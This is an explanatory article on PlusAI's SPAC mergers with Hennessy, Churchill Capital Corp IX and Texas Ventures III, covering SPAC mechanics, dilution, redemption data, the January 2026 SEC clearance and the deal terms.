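# PlusAI's January 2026 SEC clearance and its attempts to go public through a SPAC

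## How a company goes public through a SPAC merger

PlusAI, formally Plus Automation, Inc., is a Silicon Valley company that writes self-driving software for heavy trucks. On 12 January 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared effective the registration statement for PlusAI's merger with Churchill Capital Corp IX, a listed shell company. The merger would have put PlusAI on the Nasdaq exchange, but Churchill postponed its shareholder vote three times and never held it, and the merger fell through on 20 April. In September PlusAI signed with another shell, Texas Ventures Acquisition III, whose shareholders withdrew most of its cash in October.

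Both shells are special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies*, an SEC staff guidance document, defines a SPAC as a company with no operations that sells securities for cash, places substantially all of the proceeds in a trust or escrow account, and later uses the money to acquire one or more private companies. The acquired business then continues inside the listed company. Its owners can take it public this way without holding their own initial public offering (IPO), because the shell has already held one.

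### From the shell's IPO to the closing

A group called the sponsor sets up the shell. In the shell's IPO, the public typically pays $10 for a unit of one share and often a fraction of a warrant, which is a right to buy another share later at a fixed price. The $10 goes into the trust account, where it earns interest. The sponsor pays the offering expenses and running costs with its own money and gets founder shares for almost nothing, customarily about a fifth of all the shell's shares. Founder shares carry no claim on the trust. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) pointed out that if the shell never merges, the sponsor loses its money and receives nothing for its shares. The sponsor therefore has a strong reason to close a deal, even one that would leave the public shareholders worse off.

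The shell has a fixed time to find a target, commonly up to 24 months. If it misses the deadline, it must return the trust money to the public shareholders unless they vote for an extension, and an extension vote gives them another chance to withdraw their money. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Statistics* lists an extreme case from May 2026, in which a shell called PHP Ventures Acquisition extended its deadline to mid-June with a sponsor deposit of $957.30. Of 1,297 shells that had listed at least three years earlier, Boardroom Alpha counted 733 that had completed a merger, 483 that had liquidated and 81 that were still active.

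Once the SPAC has found a target, the two companies sign a merger agreement that sets the target's pre-money equity value, the agreed value of its shares before any new cash comes in. At $10 a share, the owners of a target valued at $1 billion receive 100 million shares in the merged company. Those owners mostly remain invested. According to the law firm Freshfields, the economics of many deals are closer to the sale of a minority stake to the SPAC's shareholders than to a takeover.

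When the parties sign a merger agreement, they don't know how much money will remain in the SPAC's trust at closing. To cover a possible shortfall, they often arrange a PIPE (private investment in public equity), in which selected investors commit money alongside the merger. PIPEs averaged $237 million across seven deals in the second quarter of 2026, according to Houlihan Capital's *Q2 2026 SPAC Report* (2026). But 44% of mergers closed with no extra financing in 2025, up from 4% in 2021, according to Free Writings' *The Resurgence of SPACs* (2026), a post on a securities-law blog.

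US law requires the parties to register the merged company's new shares with the SEC. They use Form S-4, which also serves as the proxy statement for the shell's shareholders. Deloitte's *Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* estimates that SEC staff usually send their first comments within 27 calendar days. Each later round takes them about two weeks. The staff may ask for an explanation, a correction or more disclosure. The company replies by letter, amends the filing, and often gets further questions about the amendments. Once it has resolved all the comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective.

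The shell must wait until then to send out the final documents and hold its vote. Under rules described in National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding SPACs and De-SPAC Transactions*, shareholders must have the documents for at least 20 calendar days before the vote, or the longest period the shell's home jurisdiction allows if that is shorter. For PlusAI's merger, the meeting was planned for 3 February, 22 days after effectiveness. If the vote passes and the other conditions are met, the parties typically close the merger within days, and the shares start trading under the new name.

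Around the time of the vote, each public shareholder also decides whether to redeem, which means exchanging shares for a proportional part of the trust. Shareholders may redeem whichever way they vote. A typical early investor holds both shares and warrants, and so may have reason to vote for the merger and still redeem. For example, a fund that bought units at $10 and can now redeem each share for $10.50 will redeem if it expects the merged company to trade at $7. But it keeps its warrants after redeeming, and it votes yes because those expire worthless if the shell liquidates. Shareholders can therefore approve a merger by a wide margin while withdrawing almost all the money in the trust.

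### What "declared effective" means

The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that staff check whether a filing meets the disclosure and accounting requirements. They do not evaluate the merits of a transaction or decide whether an investment suits anyone. They also do not guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate, which remains the company's responsibility. The staff review only some transactional filings, and a review may cover the whole filing, only the financial statements, or a single issue. The process ends when the registration statement becomes effective, which allows the companies to issue the registered shares and proceed with the merger.

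Under the *Unlawful representations* section of the U.S. Code, part of the Securities Act of 1933, an effective registration statement is not a finding by the SEC that the document is true, and it does not mean that the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" the security. It is illegal to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. In an investor alert that appears in *The SEC Warns Prospective Investors to Beware*, a note by the law firm Olshan, the SEC wrote more bluntly that it "never 'approves' an offering".

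SEC clearance allowed PlusAI's shareholder vote to go ahead, but the SEC had not judged whether the deal was sound. Some coverage suggested otherwise, including a report in the trade outlet Robotics & Automation News (2026) that US regulators had "approved a key filing" and so cleared the way for the vote. PlusAI's press release (2026), on which the story was based, used the correct term instead of "approved" and carried the standard warning, in capitals, that no authority had endorsed the merits of the offering or the accuracy of the information. It also listed the risk that redemptions could leave the combined company without enough cash to carry out its plans.

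The SEC regulates how much the parties must disclose and who is responsible for those disclosures. In January 2024, it tightened both sets of requirements (SEC, 2024). Its rules require more disclosure about dilution (the loss of value per share that comes from issuing shares for little or no money), the sponsor's compensation, and conflicts of interest. Companies that publish projections must disclose all material bases and assumptions behind them. This matters a good deal for a target with little revenue, because its valuation depends mostly on forecasts.

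The rules also require the target, in most cases, to sign the registration statement as a co-registrant. That exposes it to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over material misstatements in a registration statement. According to Fenwick's *SEC's New Disclosure Rules Impact SPACs and Target Companies*, the target's directors and its principal executive and financial officers are also exposed. SPACs also lost the safe harbor of a 1995 statute, which protects companies from some lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Traditional IPOs never had that protection, and forecasts had been one of the attractions of the SPAC route.

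These rules may change. In July 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called them "rather controversial" and said the agency would review them, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Says Rules on Blank-Check Companies to Be Reviewed* (2025). SPACs were still going public under them in June 2026, according to Free Writings.

### Dilution: an invented example

The numbers here are invented. A SPAC sells 30 million public shares at $10 each, so its trust holds $300 million, leaving interest aside. The sponsor holds 7.5 million founder shares, for which it paid next to nothing. If a fraction r of the public shares redeem, the cash behind each remaining SPAC share, in dollars, is

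300 × (1 − r) ÷ (30 × (1 − r) + 7.5)

with cash and shares both in millions. The last column of the table deducts a further $9 million in fees, 3% of the money raised, on the assumption that the fees stay the same however much cash leaves.

| Redemptions | Public shares left | Total SPAC shares | Cash delivered | Cash per share | Cash per share after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 million | 37.5 million | $300 million | $8.00 | $7.76 |
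| 50% | 15 million | 22.5 million | $150 million | $6.67 | $6.27 |
| 90% | 3 million | 10.5 million | $30 million | $2.86 | $2.00 |

Before fees, the shortfall against $10 a share is $75 million in every row, because the 7.5 million founder shares have no cash behind them. Redemptions spread that shortfall over fewer shares, since redeeming shareholders take out a full $10 a share while the founder shares remain. A PIPE that raised another $100 million at $10 a share would spread it over more shares, increasing the bottom row from $2.86 to $6.34 before fees.

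Who bears the cost of the sponsor's free shares depends on the price of the target. Suppose the target's owners receive 100 million shares for a business worth $1 billion. At 90% redemptions, the merged company is worth $1,030 million spread over 110.5 million shares, or $9.32 each, and the target's owners have borne most of that cost. If they expect this, they can ask for a higher valuation and more shares, until their stake is worth the full $1 billion. The SPAC's shares are then worth only the cash behind them, $2.86 each.

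Research from the last SPAC boom suggests that real deals were closer to the second case. In *A Sober Look at SPACs*, Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan (2021) found that for mergers between January 2019 and June 2020, the net cash behind each SPAC share at the time of the merger had a mean of $4.10 and a median of $5.70. The figure was somewhat higher over the following year and a half, but still far below $10. They concluded that the costs fell on shareholders who still held SPAC shares at the merger, not on the companies going public. A later essay, *Net Cash Per Share*, separates two losses that are often both called "dilution": shares issued for too little, and cash spent on the way to the merger, such as the fees in the table.

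The first study covered only 47 mergers, a limitation Klausner and Ohlrogge (2023) acknowledged in *Was the SPAC Crash Predictable?*, which used a larger set. Investors also redeem more shares when they think little of the target, so low cash per share and poor returns would be somewhat correlated even if the founder shares did no harm. The $75 million calculation is correct either way, but it is harder to say how much of the later losses it explains.

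### Redemptions and returns in 2025 and 2026

Whether redemptions have eased since the boom depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs* (Ritter, 2026), a University of Florida data set, shows that mean redemption rates for the 43 mergers of 2025 dropped sharply in the second half of the year. Free Writings took the same drop as a sign of improving investor confidence, but the medians reported by the valuation firm Houlihan Capital barely support that reading. In the table below, the merger counts for 2025 are Ritter's; the later figures come from Houlihan Capital's *Q4 2025 SPAC Report* (2026) and *Q1 2026 SPAC Report* (2026), and from the second-quarter report. The return column compares the share price seven days after closing with the redemption price, so it measures what a shareholder gained or lost by keeping the shares instead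 of redeeming them.

| Quarter | Mergers | Mean redemption, Ritter | Median redemption, Houlihan Capital | Median seven-day return, Houlihan Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 94.7% | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 13 | 97.6% | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 12 | 78.8% | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | 8 | 68.3% | 94.5% | +3.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 10 | – | 90.2% | −13.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 12 | – | 90.8% | −31.6% |

In the last quarter of 2025, the mean redemption rate was 68.3% and the median was 94.5%. With so few mergers, the mean was probably pulled down by a handful of deals that kept most of their cash, while the typical deal lost nearly all of it. The medians for 2026 are slightly below Houlihan Capital's three-year averages, so redemptions may be falling a little, but a company that signs with a SPAC should still expect investors to redeem about nine-tenths of the trust.

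The returns are just as uneven. The average seven-day return in the second quarter of 2026 was −16.4%, and it would have been about −34% without Boost Run, which gained 178.7%. Einride, a Swedish electric and self-driving freight truck company that is probably the closest comparison to PlusAI in the group, lost 8.2%. Houlihan Capital's *SPAC Market Intelligence* (2026) ranks the third quarter's post-closing returns among the weakest in recent memory.

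Returns look worse over longer holding periods. In Ritter's data, shares in the 43 companies that completed mergers in 2025 fell by an average of 57.1% from $10 by the end of the year. This average weights every company equally. Ritter cautions that weighting by the public's cash would make the average loss smaller, because the mergers with the heaviest redemptions tend to do worst afterwards. Gahng, Ritter and Zhang (2023) similarly noted that redemptions on the worst deals in earlier years limited how much money public investors lost. In late November 2026, Boardroom Alpha's *DeSPAC tracker* had prices for 44 companies that had completed a SPAC merger in the previous twelve months. Thirty-two traded below $5, and one traded at $10 or above.

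## 2016 to 2024: PlusAI's early years and the cancelled Hennessy merger

Stanford University classmates founded PlusAI in 2016, according to Transport Topics' *Plus Weighs IPO of Non-China Business*. The co-founders include David Liu, the chief executive, and Shawn Kerrigan, who was chief operating officer in 2021. The company, which called itself Plus.ai and then Plus in these years, set out to write all the software a heavy truck needs to drive itself on long-haul routes. It aimed for Level 4 automation, in which no human needs to take over as long as the truck stays within specified roads and conditions. It had headquarters in California and Suzhou, China.

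By the autumn of 2021 PlusAI had raised about $800 million, largely from Chinese companies, according to FreightWaves' *Endangered SPAC?*. Early investors included Sequoia Capital China and Full Truck Alliance, whose app connects Chinese truck drivers with people who need to ship goods. According to *满帮收购的自动驾驶名企，谋求第三次SPAC上市* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 金融界, PlusAI was close to raising about $200 million in 2019 at a valuation above $1 billion, and in March 2021 it raised $220 million from a group led by the investment firms FountainVest and ClearVue, which brought that round to $420 million. The other $200 million had come from CITIC Private Equity, Guotai Junan International and Wanxiang International, with a further contribution from Full Truck Alliance, according to GPCA's *CPE, Guotai Junan, and Wanxiang Invest USD200m in Chinese Autonomous Driving Technology*. If the 2019 round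 closed at the planned size, these rounds account for about $620 million of the $800 million.

### The Hennessy agreement

On 7 May 2021 PlusAI signed a merger agreement with Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V, a SPAC that had raised $345 million in its IPO that January. The merged company was to trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol PLAV. Sidley (2021), the law firm that represented Hennessy, put the deal's implied pro forma equity value at $3.3 billion. This figure treats the merger as already closed, so it includes the new cash and the SPAC's own shares.

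PlusAI's existing shareholders expected to own about 80% of the merged company, a stake worth roughly $2.6 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Self-driving truck firm PlusAI takes third run at listing* (2026) lists the merged company's $3.3 billion valuation alongside the $1.2 billion of the Churchill deal and the $800 million of the Texas Ventures III deal. Because the $800 million is a pre-money value, the $2.6 billion stake is the better figure to compare with the later deals. Measured from that stake, the fall to $800 million is about 70%, rather than the 76% calculated from $3.3 billion.

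The parties expected up to about $500 million in gross proceeds. *Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V* (Marvin, 2020), a SPAC profile later updated with the deal terms, lists the sources as the $345 million in the trust, assuming no redemptions, and a $150 million PIPE from investors including funds managed by BlackRock and the D. E. Shaw group. Only the PIPE was committed. If shareholders had redeemed 90% of the trust, as is typical in 2026, PlusAI would have received about $185 million before fees.

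Marvin also gives an enterprise value (roughly the equity value minus net cash) of $2.473 billion, although PlusAI expected its first revenue from mass-produced and retrofitted trucks only that year.

PlusAI's product, PlusDrive, used radar, cameras and lidar (laser-based distance sensing) to drive a truck while a human driver supervised. The driver had to stay alert and ready to take over, so PlusDrive was driver assistance, though PlusAI hoped the software would reach Level 4. PlusAI called it a "driver-in" product, but Crowe (2021), in *SPAC merger for Plus’ autonomous trucks called off*, described it as a Level 4 system, and the deal materials called the supervised trucks "SL4".

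In China, the state-owned manufacturer FAW, then the world's largest maker of heavy trucks, was to install PlusAI's system in its J7L3 trucks at the factory. In the United States, PlusAI fitted the system to trucks that fleets already owned. Amazon ordered 1,000 systems in June 2021 and acquired an option to buy up to 20% of PlusAI. PlusAI also reported thousands of pre-orders, but a spokeswoman declined to tell FreightWaves how many systems Amazon had received.

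Unlike its American competitors, PlusAI sold a supervised product first. It planned to earn money from this product, PlusDrive, while customers' trucks gathered the data needed to show that the software was safe without a driver. PlusAI was aiming for 8 billion miles of real-world driving by 2024, the year in which it hoped to remove the driver, according to FreightWaves' *Plus delivering autonomous systems in China after equipping Amazon trucks in US*. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, a plausible figure for long-haul trucking, that would take an average of nearly 27,000 trucks on the road throughout 2022, 2023 and 2024. PlusAI's forecast of tens of thousands of supervised trucks within a few years was consistent with that target, but the company had only just begun deliveries.

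### Why the merger ended

PlusAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 25 June and announced the submission a few days later (Plus, 2021). It used Form F-4, the foreign-company equivalent of Form S-4, because the company to be listed was incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

On 27 September Hennessy disclosed that the merger was unlikely to close by 8 November, the date after which either side could end the agreement. The two companies were discussing restructuring the deal. PlusAI had stopped mentioning the merger in its press releases. A spokeswoman told FreightWaves that this was to avoid "five pages of legal disclaimers".

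The companies cancelled the merger on 8 November 2021. In their joint statement, *Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V and Plus Mutually Agree to Terminate Business* (2021), they cited "recent developments in the regulatory environment outside of the United States" and said PlusAI was pursuing a possible restructuring of parts of its business, after which they might discuss a new merger. Hennessy Capital Investment Corp. V added in its SEC filing the same day that neither side was obliged to agree to one. Neither owed the other a termination fee.

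The statement didn't name a country, but a PlusAI spokesperson confirmed to Crowe that it referred to China. Beijing hadn't necessarily blocked the deal, however. Hennessy had reported in the September filing that PlusAI had received no inquiries or notices of investigation from any government, and that no Chinese government body had denied it any permission it had requested.

The pressure seems to have come through Full Truck Alliance, which held more than 30% of PlusAI. Full Truck Alliance raised nearly $1.6 billion in a New York listing in June 2021, and about two weeks later China's cyberspace regulator extended a data-security inquiry to it. In a Reuters report that The Star published as *Plus splits US, China operations as tensions rise* (2023), two unnamed sources said Full Truck Alliance had persuaded PlusAI to pull back, partly because it worried about how its stake would look to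 Chinese regulators. PlusAI confirmed that Full Truck Alliance had suggested pausing the listing after the inquiry began.

Other Chinese-linked companies were in similar trouble. Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving cars, suspended its own SPAC merger in August 2021 after failing to get assurances from Beijing that it would not become a target.

A cooling SPAC market might also have contributed, but this explanation is weaker because two competitors in self-driving trucks, Aurora and Embark, were due to complete SPAC mergers within days of PlusAI's deadline.

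American regulators were a further risk. FreightWaves suggested that PlusAI's Chinese ownership could draw attention from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. TuSimple, another competitor, was already negotiating with the committee. Liu had told FreightWaves in July that PlusAI was "very compliant" with existing rules and that the geopolitical situation was "quite complicated". The companies did not cite American regulation when they cancelled the merger.

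### Separating the Chinese business

After the cancellation, PlusAI first looked at listing only its American and European operations. In early 2022 it was considering a private fundraising that would value the whole business at about $3 billion, followed by a traditional IPO of those operations, according to people who spoke to Transport Topics. The discussions were at an early stage, and no such IPO followed.

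Instead, PlusAI split into two companies, a process one person involved compared to "separating conjoined twins". It had completed the separation by October 2023. The Chinese company, Zhijia Technology, would develop self-driving trucks for China with Full Truck Alliance. The American company kept the name Plus and the markets outside China. Full Truck Alliance swapped some of its shares in PlusAI for a larger stake in Zhijia.

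Two of Reuters' sources said most of PlusAI's business was in China before the split. PlusAI also lost its interest in Suzhou Zhito Technology, a joint venture with FAW formed in 2019. According to Jiemian's *Full Truck Alliance inherits Plus.ai smart-driving team*, its 16% stake was to pass to Full Truck Alliance as part of the transaction.

Accounts differ on when Full Truck Alliance took control of the Chinese business. Reuters' sources described it as Zhijia's controlling shareholder in 2023. But in its results for the third quarter of 2025, Full Truck Alliance (2025) reported that it had bought a majority of Giga.AI, formerly Plus PRC Holding, through a further investment completed on 9 July 2025. It began to consolidate the business, including all of its revenue and costs in its own accounts, only after that investment. Full Truck Alliance was therefore probably the largest shareholder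 from 2023, without a majority until 2025. It was still consolidating Giga.AI in the second quarter of 2026 (Full Truck Alliance, 2026).

Some Chinese coverage treats the two companies as one. 金融界 describes PlusAI in a headline as acquired by Full Truck Alliance, and its article credits PlusAI with delivering more than 100 driver-assistance trucks to the courier SF Express in July 2025. It also puts Full Truck Alliance's stake at 80.8% and the total price at about 1.376 billion yuan (roughly $193 million), which it compares with the $3.3 billion valuation of 2021.

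Full Truck Alliance's results show that it bought a majority stake in the former Chinese holding company, not in the California company that signed with Churchill and Texas Ventures III. The 1.376 billion yuan figure therefore doesn't indicate what PlusAI is worth. The 80.8% figure for the stake comes from the press report, since the results specify only a majority.

The separation removed the immediate obstacle of 2021, since a Chinese inquiry into Full Truck Alliance would no longer affect PlusAI through a shared Chinese business. Full Truck Alliance may have remained a shareholder, however. PlusAI told Reuters only that the swap had reduced Full Truck Alliance's stake in the American company.

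### From retrofits to factory-built trucks

The split also changed what PlusAI had to sell, because its factory installations had been with FAW in China. Elsewhere it mainly had retrofits, such as the Amazon order, and development work with the engine maker Cummins and the European truck maker Iveco. It needed other manufacturers to put its software into new trucks outside China, and had started looking for them before the Hennessy deal collapsed. In October 2021 it announced that it had hired Sun-Mi Choi, a business development director at the car-parts supplier Bosch, to expand in Europe and work more closely with truck makers there.

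By 2024 PlusAI had moved its main effort from PlusDrive retrofits to SuperDrive, Level 4 software that truck makers install at the factory. Its partners now include Iveco, Hyundai and the Traton group's International, Scania and MAN brands, according to Transport Topics' *PlusAI Moves a Step Closer to Going Public*.

The change makes engineering sense. A driver can take over if a supervised system fails, but a truck with nobody in the cab needs backup steering, braking and power, which are much easier to design into a new truck than to add to an old one. The manufacturer can also test the whole vehicle and service it through its dealers.

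The drawback is that PlusAI now depends on truck manufacturers' production schedules. It could sell a retrofit as soon as a fleet wanted one, and each sale was supposed to bring in both money and driving data. It can't sell SuperDrive at scale until manufacturers are ready to build the trucks.

In 2021 PlusAI planned to reach full autonomy by the end of 2024. TuSimple, Embark, Kodiak and Waymo's trucking division had similar targets, and Aurora was aiming for late 2023. PlusAI now aims to launch factory-built driverless trucks in 2027.

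## June 2025 to January 2026: the Churchill agreement and the SEC review

On 5 June 2025 PlusAI signed a merger agreement with its second SPAC, Churchill Capital Corp IX. According to Willkie (2025), the law firm that advised Churchill on the deal, the companies expected the merger to raise up to $300 million before costs and to fund PlusAI through the planned 2027 launch.

The agreement valued PlusAI's equity at $1.2 billion pre-money, less than half of the roughly $2.6 billion that the existing owners' stake had been worth on paper in the Hennessy deal. Both boards approved the merger and expected to close it in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Firm Plus to Go Public Via Churchill SPAC*. Churchill would move its incorporation from the Cayman Islands to Delaware, change its name to PlusAI Holdings, Inc., and trade on Nasdaq under the symbol PLS.

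Churchill had put $287.5 million into its trust after its IPO in May 2024. Churchill Capital Corp IX's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists the trust at about $308 million at the end of 2025, or about $10.70 per redeemable public share. The expected $300 million was therefore roughly the amount in the trust, assuming no redemptions. Unlike the Hennessy deal, the Churchill deal doesn't seem to have included a PIPE.

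### What PlusAI's owners would receive

The agreement priced the merged company's shares at $10 each, so a $1.2 billion valuation meant about 120 million shares for PlusAI's owners. Each PlusAI share would convert at the same exchange ratio:

exchange ratio = ($1.2 billion ÷ number of PlusAI shares) ÷ $10

If PlusAI had a hypothetical 300 million shares, each would be worth $4 and would convert into 0.4 of a share in the merged company. The share count included preferred stock, vested stock options, warrants and shares owed under a "simple agreement for future equity", in which an investor pays now and gets shares later. Employees' unvested awards were not in the count but would convert at the same ratio, so any that vested later would add to the 120 million shares.

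PlusAI could raise more equity before closing without reducing its existing owners' share of the deal, because the agreement added the net proceeds to the $1.2 billion. A $50 million round, for example, would have added 5 million shares.

PlusAI's owners could also receive up to 15 million earnout shares, in three batches of 5 million, if the share price reached set targets within five years. The price had to reach a target on 15 trading days within a window of 180, so a short spike was less likely to earn them shares. A sale of the company at a high enough price would also have counted as reaching a target.

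The owners who signed the registration rights agreement had to hold half of their shares for 180 days, or less if the stock traded at $12 or more on 15 trading days. They had to hold the other half for 360 days, or less if the stock traded at $14 or more on 15 trading days. Similar restrictions applied to PlusAI's other former shareholders.

Each group's stake in the merged company would depend on how many public shares were redeemed. The table below uses the year-end redemption price of $10.70. It counts 120 million shares for PlusAI's owners, 28.75 million public shares before redemptions, and 7.9 million shares for the sponsor. It excludes warrants, earnout shares and unvested awards.

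| Redemptions | Cash from the trust | Cash per SPAC share | PlusAI's owners | Public shareholders | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $308 million | $8.39 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | $154 million | $6.90 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| 90% | $31 million | $2.85 | 92% | 2% | 6% |

The merged company would have owed Churchill's IPO underwriters a deferred fee of $10.1 million out of this cash, payable only if a merger closed. At 90% redemptions, that fee alone would have taken about a third of the money. Because it included a PIPE, the Hennessy deal would have delivered about six times as much cash as Churchill's at the same redemption rate.

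Churchill also had about 7.4 million warrants, which would have remained outstanding however many shares were redeemed. They would have diluted the other shareholders only if the stock had risen above their $11.50 exercise price, and exercising them would have brought the company up to $85 million.

### Churchill's sponsor and its incentives

Churchill's chairman and chief executive was Michael Klein, who had worked at Citi and Salomon Smith Barney before founding the advisory firm M. Klein and Company, according to the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital. Jay Taragin was finance chief of both M. Klein and Churchill. The same group had taken the electric car maker Lucid public through an earlier SPAC.

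The sponsor, an affiliate of Klein's firm, held 7,187,500 founder shares, worth about $72 million at $10 each. It had also bought 725,000 private units when Churchill went public. If it paid the usual $10 per unit, or $7.25 million in total, it would have recovered that money at a share price of about 92 cents after the merger. A public shareholder who kept a share gave up $10.70 in cash. Churchill Capital Corp IX warned in its annual report that the founder shares would probably be worth far more than the sponsor had paid for them, even if the stock fell well below the redemption price.

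Others involved in the deal would also benefit if it closed. M. Klein and Company worked with a group of former executives who helped find targets and would share in the gains on the founder shares only after a merger. Churchill could also hire the firm as a financial adviser. Citigroup had led the underwriting of Churchill's IPO, and Ropes & Gray, which represented the bank, lists it as capital markets adviser on the PlusAI merger. Citigroup was therefore working on the deal while belonging to the group that would collect the $10.1 million fee if it closed. None of this is unusual for a SPAC, but it means few of the professionals involved had a financial reason to argue for abandoning the deal.

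Nasdaq requires a SPAC's target to be worth at least 80% of the trust, or roughly $230 million in this case. Churchill's board could judge this itself unless it felt unable to, and it found PlusAI's value to be "substantially in excess" of the minimum. But a company worth $400 million would also have passed comfortably, so the finding is weak support for a price of $1.2 billion.

PlusAI was also an odd match for Churchill's published criteria for a target, which included having generated strong and sustainable free cash flow or having the potential to do so in the near term. PlusAI had a history of losses and did not plan to launch its main product commercially until 2027. However, Churchill had reserved the right to depart from its criteria as long as it told shareholders.

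Churchill's share price is a better indication of what investors thought. On 30 June 2025, a few weeks after the announcement, it was about $10.52, based on the market value in the annual report. While the merger was pending, Renaissance Capital listed the stock at 7% above its $10 offer price, or about $10.70. The redemption price at the end of the year was also about $10.70, so investors were paying almost nothing above that for the chance to own part of PlusAI.

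The same listing showed another of Klein's SPACs, Churchill Capital Corp X, trading 46% above its offer price after it agreed to merge with Infleqtion, a developer of quantum computers. A Churchill X shareholder who redeemed would have given up around $4 a share. Churchill IX's shareholders would have given up almost nothing, so the companies had good reason to expect many of them to redeem.

### Closing conditions and the September amendments

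The merger could not close until the antitrust waiting period had ended, the SEC had declared the Form S-4 effective, Nasdaq had agreed to list the shares, and both companies' shareholders had approved the deal. Churchill also needed at least $5,000,001 of net tangible assets. Churchill could refuse to close if holders of more than 5% of PlusAI's shares exercised their right under Delaware law to demand cash instead of accepting the merger terms.

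There was little doubt that PlusAI's shareholders would approve the merger, because holders of enough shares to carry the vote had agreed in advance to support it. They would approve it by written consent, and Churchill could cancel the agreement if PlusAI did not deliver that consent within 48 hours of the registration statement becoming effective.

Churchill's shareholder vote also looked manageable. The sponsor held about 22% of the shares and had promised to vote them in favor and not redeem them. If every share voted and a simple majority was enough, Churchill needed only about 36% of the public shares in favor. Keeping the cash was much harder than winning the vote, because shareholders could vote yes and still redeem their shares.

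Under the original agreement, PlusAI could refuse to close if the trust, after redemptions, and any new financing together came to less than $100 million before expenses. At $10.70 a share, the trust alone would have fallen short if shareholders redeemed more than about two-thirds of the public shares. The mean redemption rate in Ritter's data was 79% for SPAC mergers that closed in the third quarter of 2025.

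On 18 September 2025 the parties removed the condition and gave the sponsor better terms. Under the earlier version, 1,078,125 of the founder shares, or 15%, would have been unvested at closing, and the sponsor would have lost them if certain later conditions were not met. The amendment dropped this arrangement, so all the sponsor's founder shares would be vested at closing.

Both changes favored the sponsor, and it's hard to see what PlusAI got in return. The cash condition protected PlusAI, which could have waived it at closing if it still wanted the deal. PlusAI gave up that choice by deleting the condition in September. It may have wanted the listing even with little cash, because a listed company can sell more shares later, or it may have thought a firmer deal would help attract other investors.

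Churchill's annual report, filed in February 2026, records the removal of the $100 million condition but still lists a $100 million minimum among the conditions that protect PlusAI. The list is probably older text that nobody updated, since the report gives specific details and a date for the amendment.

Either company could terminate the agreement if the merger had not closed by 17 February 2026. Churchill's articles gave it until 6 May 2026 to complete a merger, or until 6 August if it had signed an agreement by then.

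### The Form S-4 at the SEC

Churchill filed the Form S-4 on 19 September 2025, the day after the amendments, under registration number 333-290370. Deloitte estimates that a first response takes 27 days, so SEC staff would have sent comments in mid-October. But the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and the SEC did little routine review work during that time. The shutdown probably explains much of the gap before the first amended filing on 5 December.

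The companies had aimed to close in the fourth quarter of 2025, but on 30 December they announced another amendment and gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new target, according to Benzinga's *PlusAI Files Amended SEC Registration Statement For SPAC Merger With Churchill IX* (2025). The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 12 January, 115 days after the first filing.

FreightWaves' *PlusAI clears SEC hurdle for SPAC merger, eyes February debut* (2026), based on an interview with Liu, describes a longer SEC review, of six months. But Liu said PlusAI had spent the past six months "working through getting our S-4 filing declared effective", which would include the time spent writing the document. He put a typical SEC review at about three months. If the six-week shutdown delayed the companies for most of its length, PlusAI's review was not slow.

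The same report dates effectiveness to late January, which is almost certainly a mistake. PlusAI's announcement on 13 January and Churchill's annual report both give the date as 12 January. A late-January date would also probably have left too little time for the 20-day notice period before the vote on 3 February.

Shareholders could not have read the SEC's questions before that vote. SEC staff publish their comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. For a review that ended on 12 January, the earliest date was 10 February, a week after the planned meeting. Shareholders could compare successive versions of the S-4 to see what had changed, but they could not tell which changes the staff had asked for.

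### Losses and risks

The S-4 ran to about 800 pages and covered PlusAI's business plan, finances and risks. PlusAI summarized those risks in its January announcement, warning that it might never commercialize its technology, that it had a history of net losses and a short operating record, and that it might need more money.

PlusAI's losses appear to have grown quickly before the split from the Chinese business. Its *Exhibit 99.4*, from the time of the Hennessy deal, reports a comprehensive loss attributable to ordinary shareholders of $29.8 million in one period and $86.6 million in the other, apparently the later one. Comprehensive loss includes items such as currency movements as well as net loss. These accounts belong to the old Cayman Islands parent company, so they are a poor guide to the American company's losses by 2025, but they suggest that even the full $300 million was not an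 especially large sum for a company trying to reach a commercial launch.

PlusAI also listed its reliance on strategic partners, a risk that had grown with the move from retrofits to factory-built trucks. If a manufacturer postponed its driverless trucks, PlusAI would still have to pay its engineers.

Two other items concerned the quality of PlusAI's numbers. One was its "use and reporting of business and operational metrics". PlusAI had opened its account of recent progress with three measures of how close SuperDrive was to commercial use, all of which had improved in the second half of 2025. SuperDrive was not yet on sale and investors had little else to judge it by, so their assessment depended heavily on how PlusAI defined and calculated those measures.

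The other was whether the merged company could maintain its internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. A listed company has to assess these controls every year. Many private companies have never done so and have to hire finance staff and build the systems around the time they list.

Nearly every young company that goes public lists risks of this kind, and PlusAI did not rank them or give probabilities. Shareholders could estimate the redemption risk, though, because they knew the size of the trust and the redemption price, could look up how many people had redeemed in other recent mergers, and could see that Churchill's shares were trading at about the redemption price.

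### What the companies expected in January

Churchill called its shareholder meeting for 3 February. Liu told FreightWaves that PlusAI would be a public company that month, after about four weeks of final preparations, but Transport Topics reported that the listing might come before the end of the quarter.

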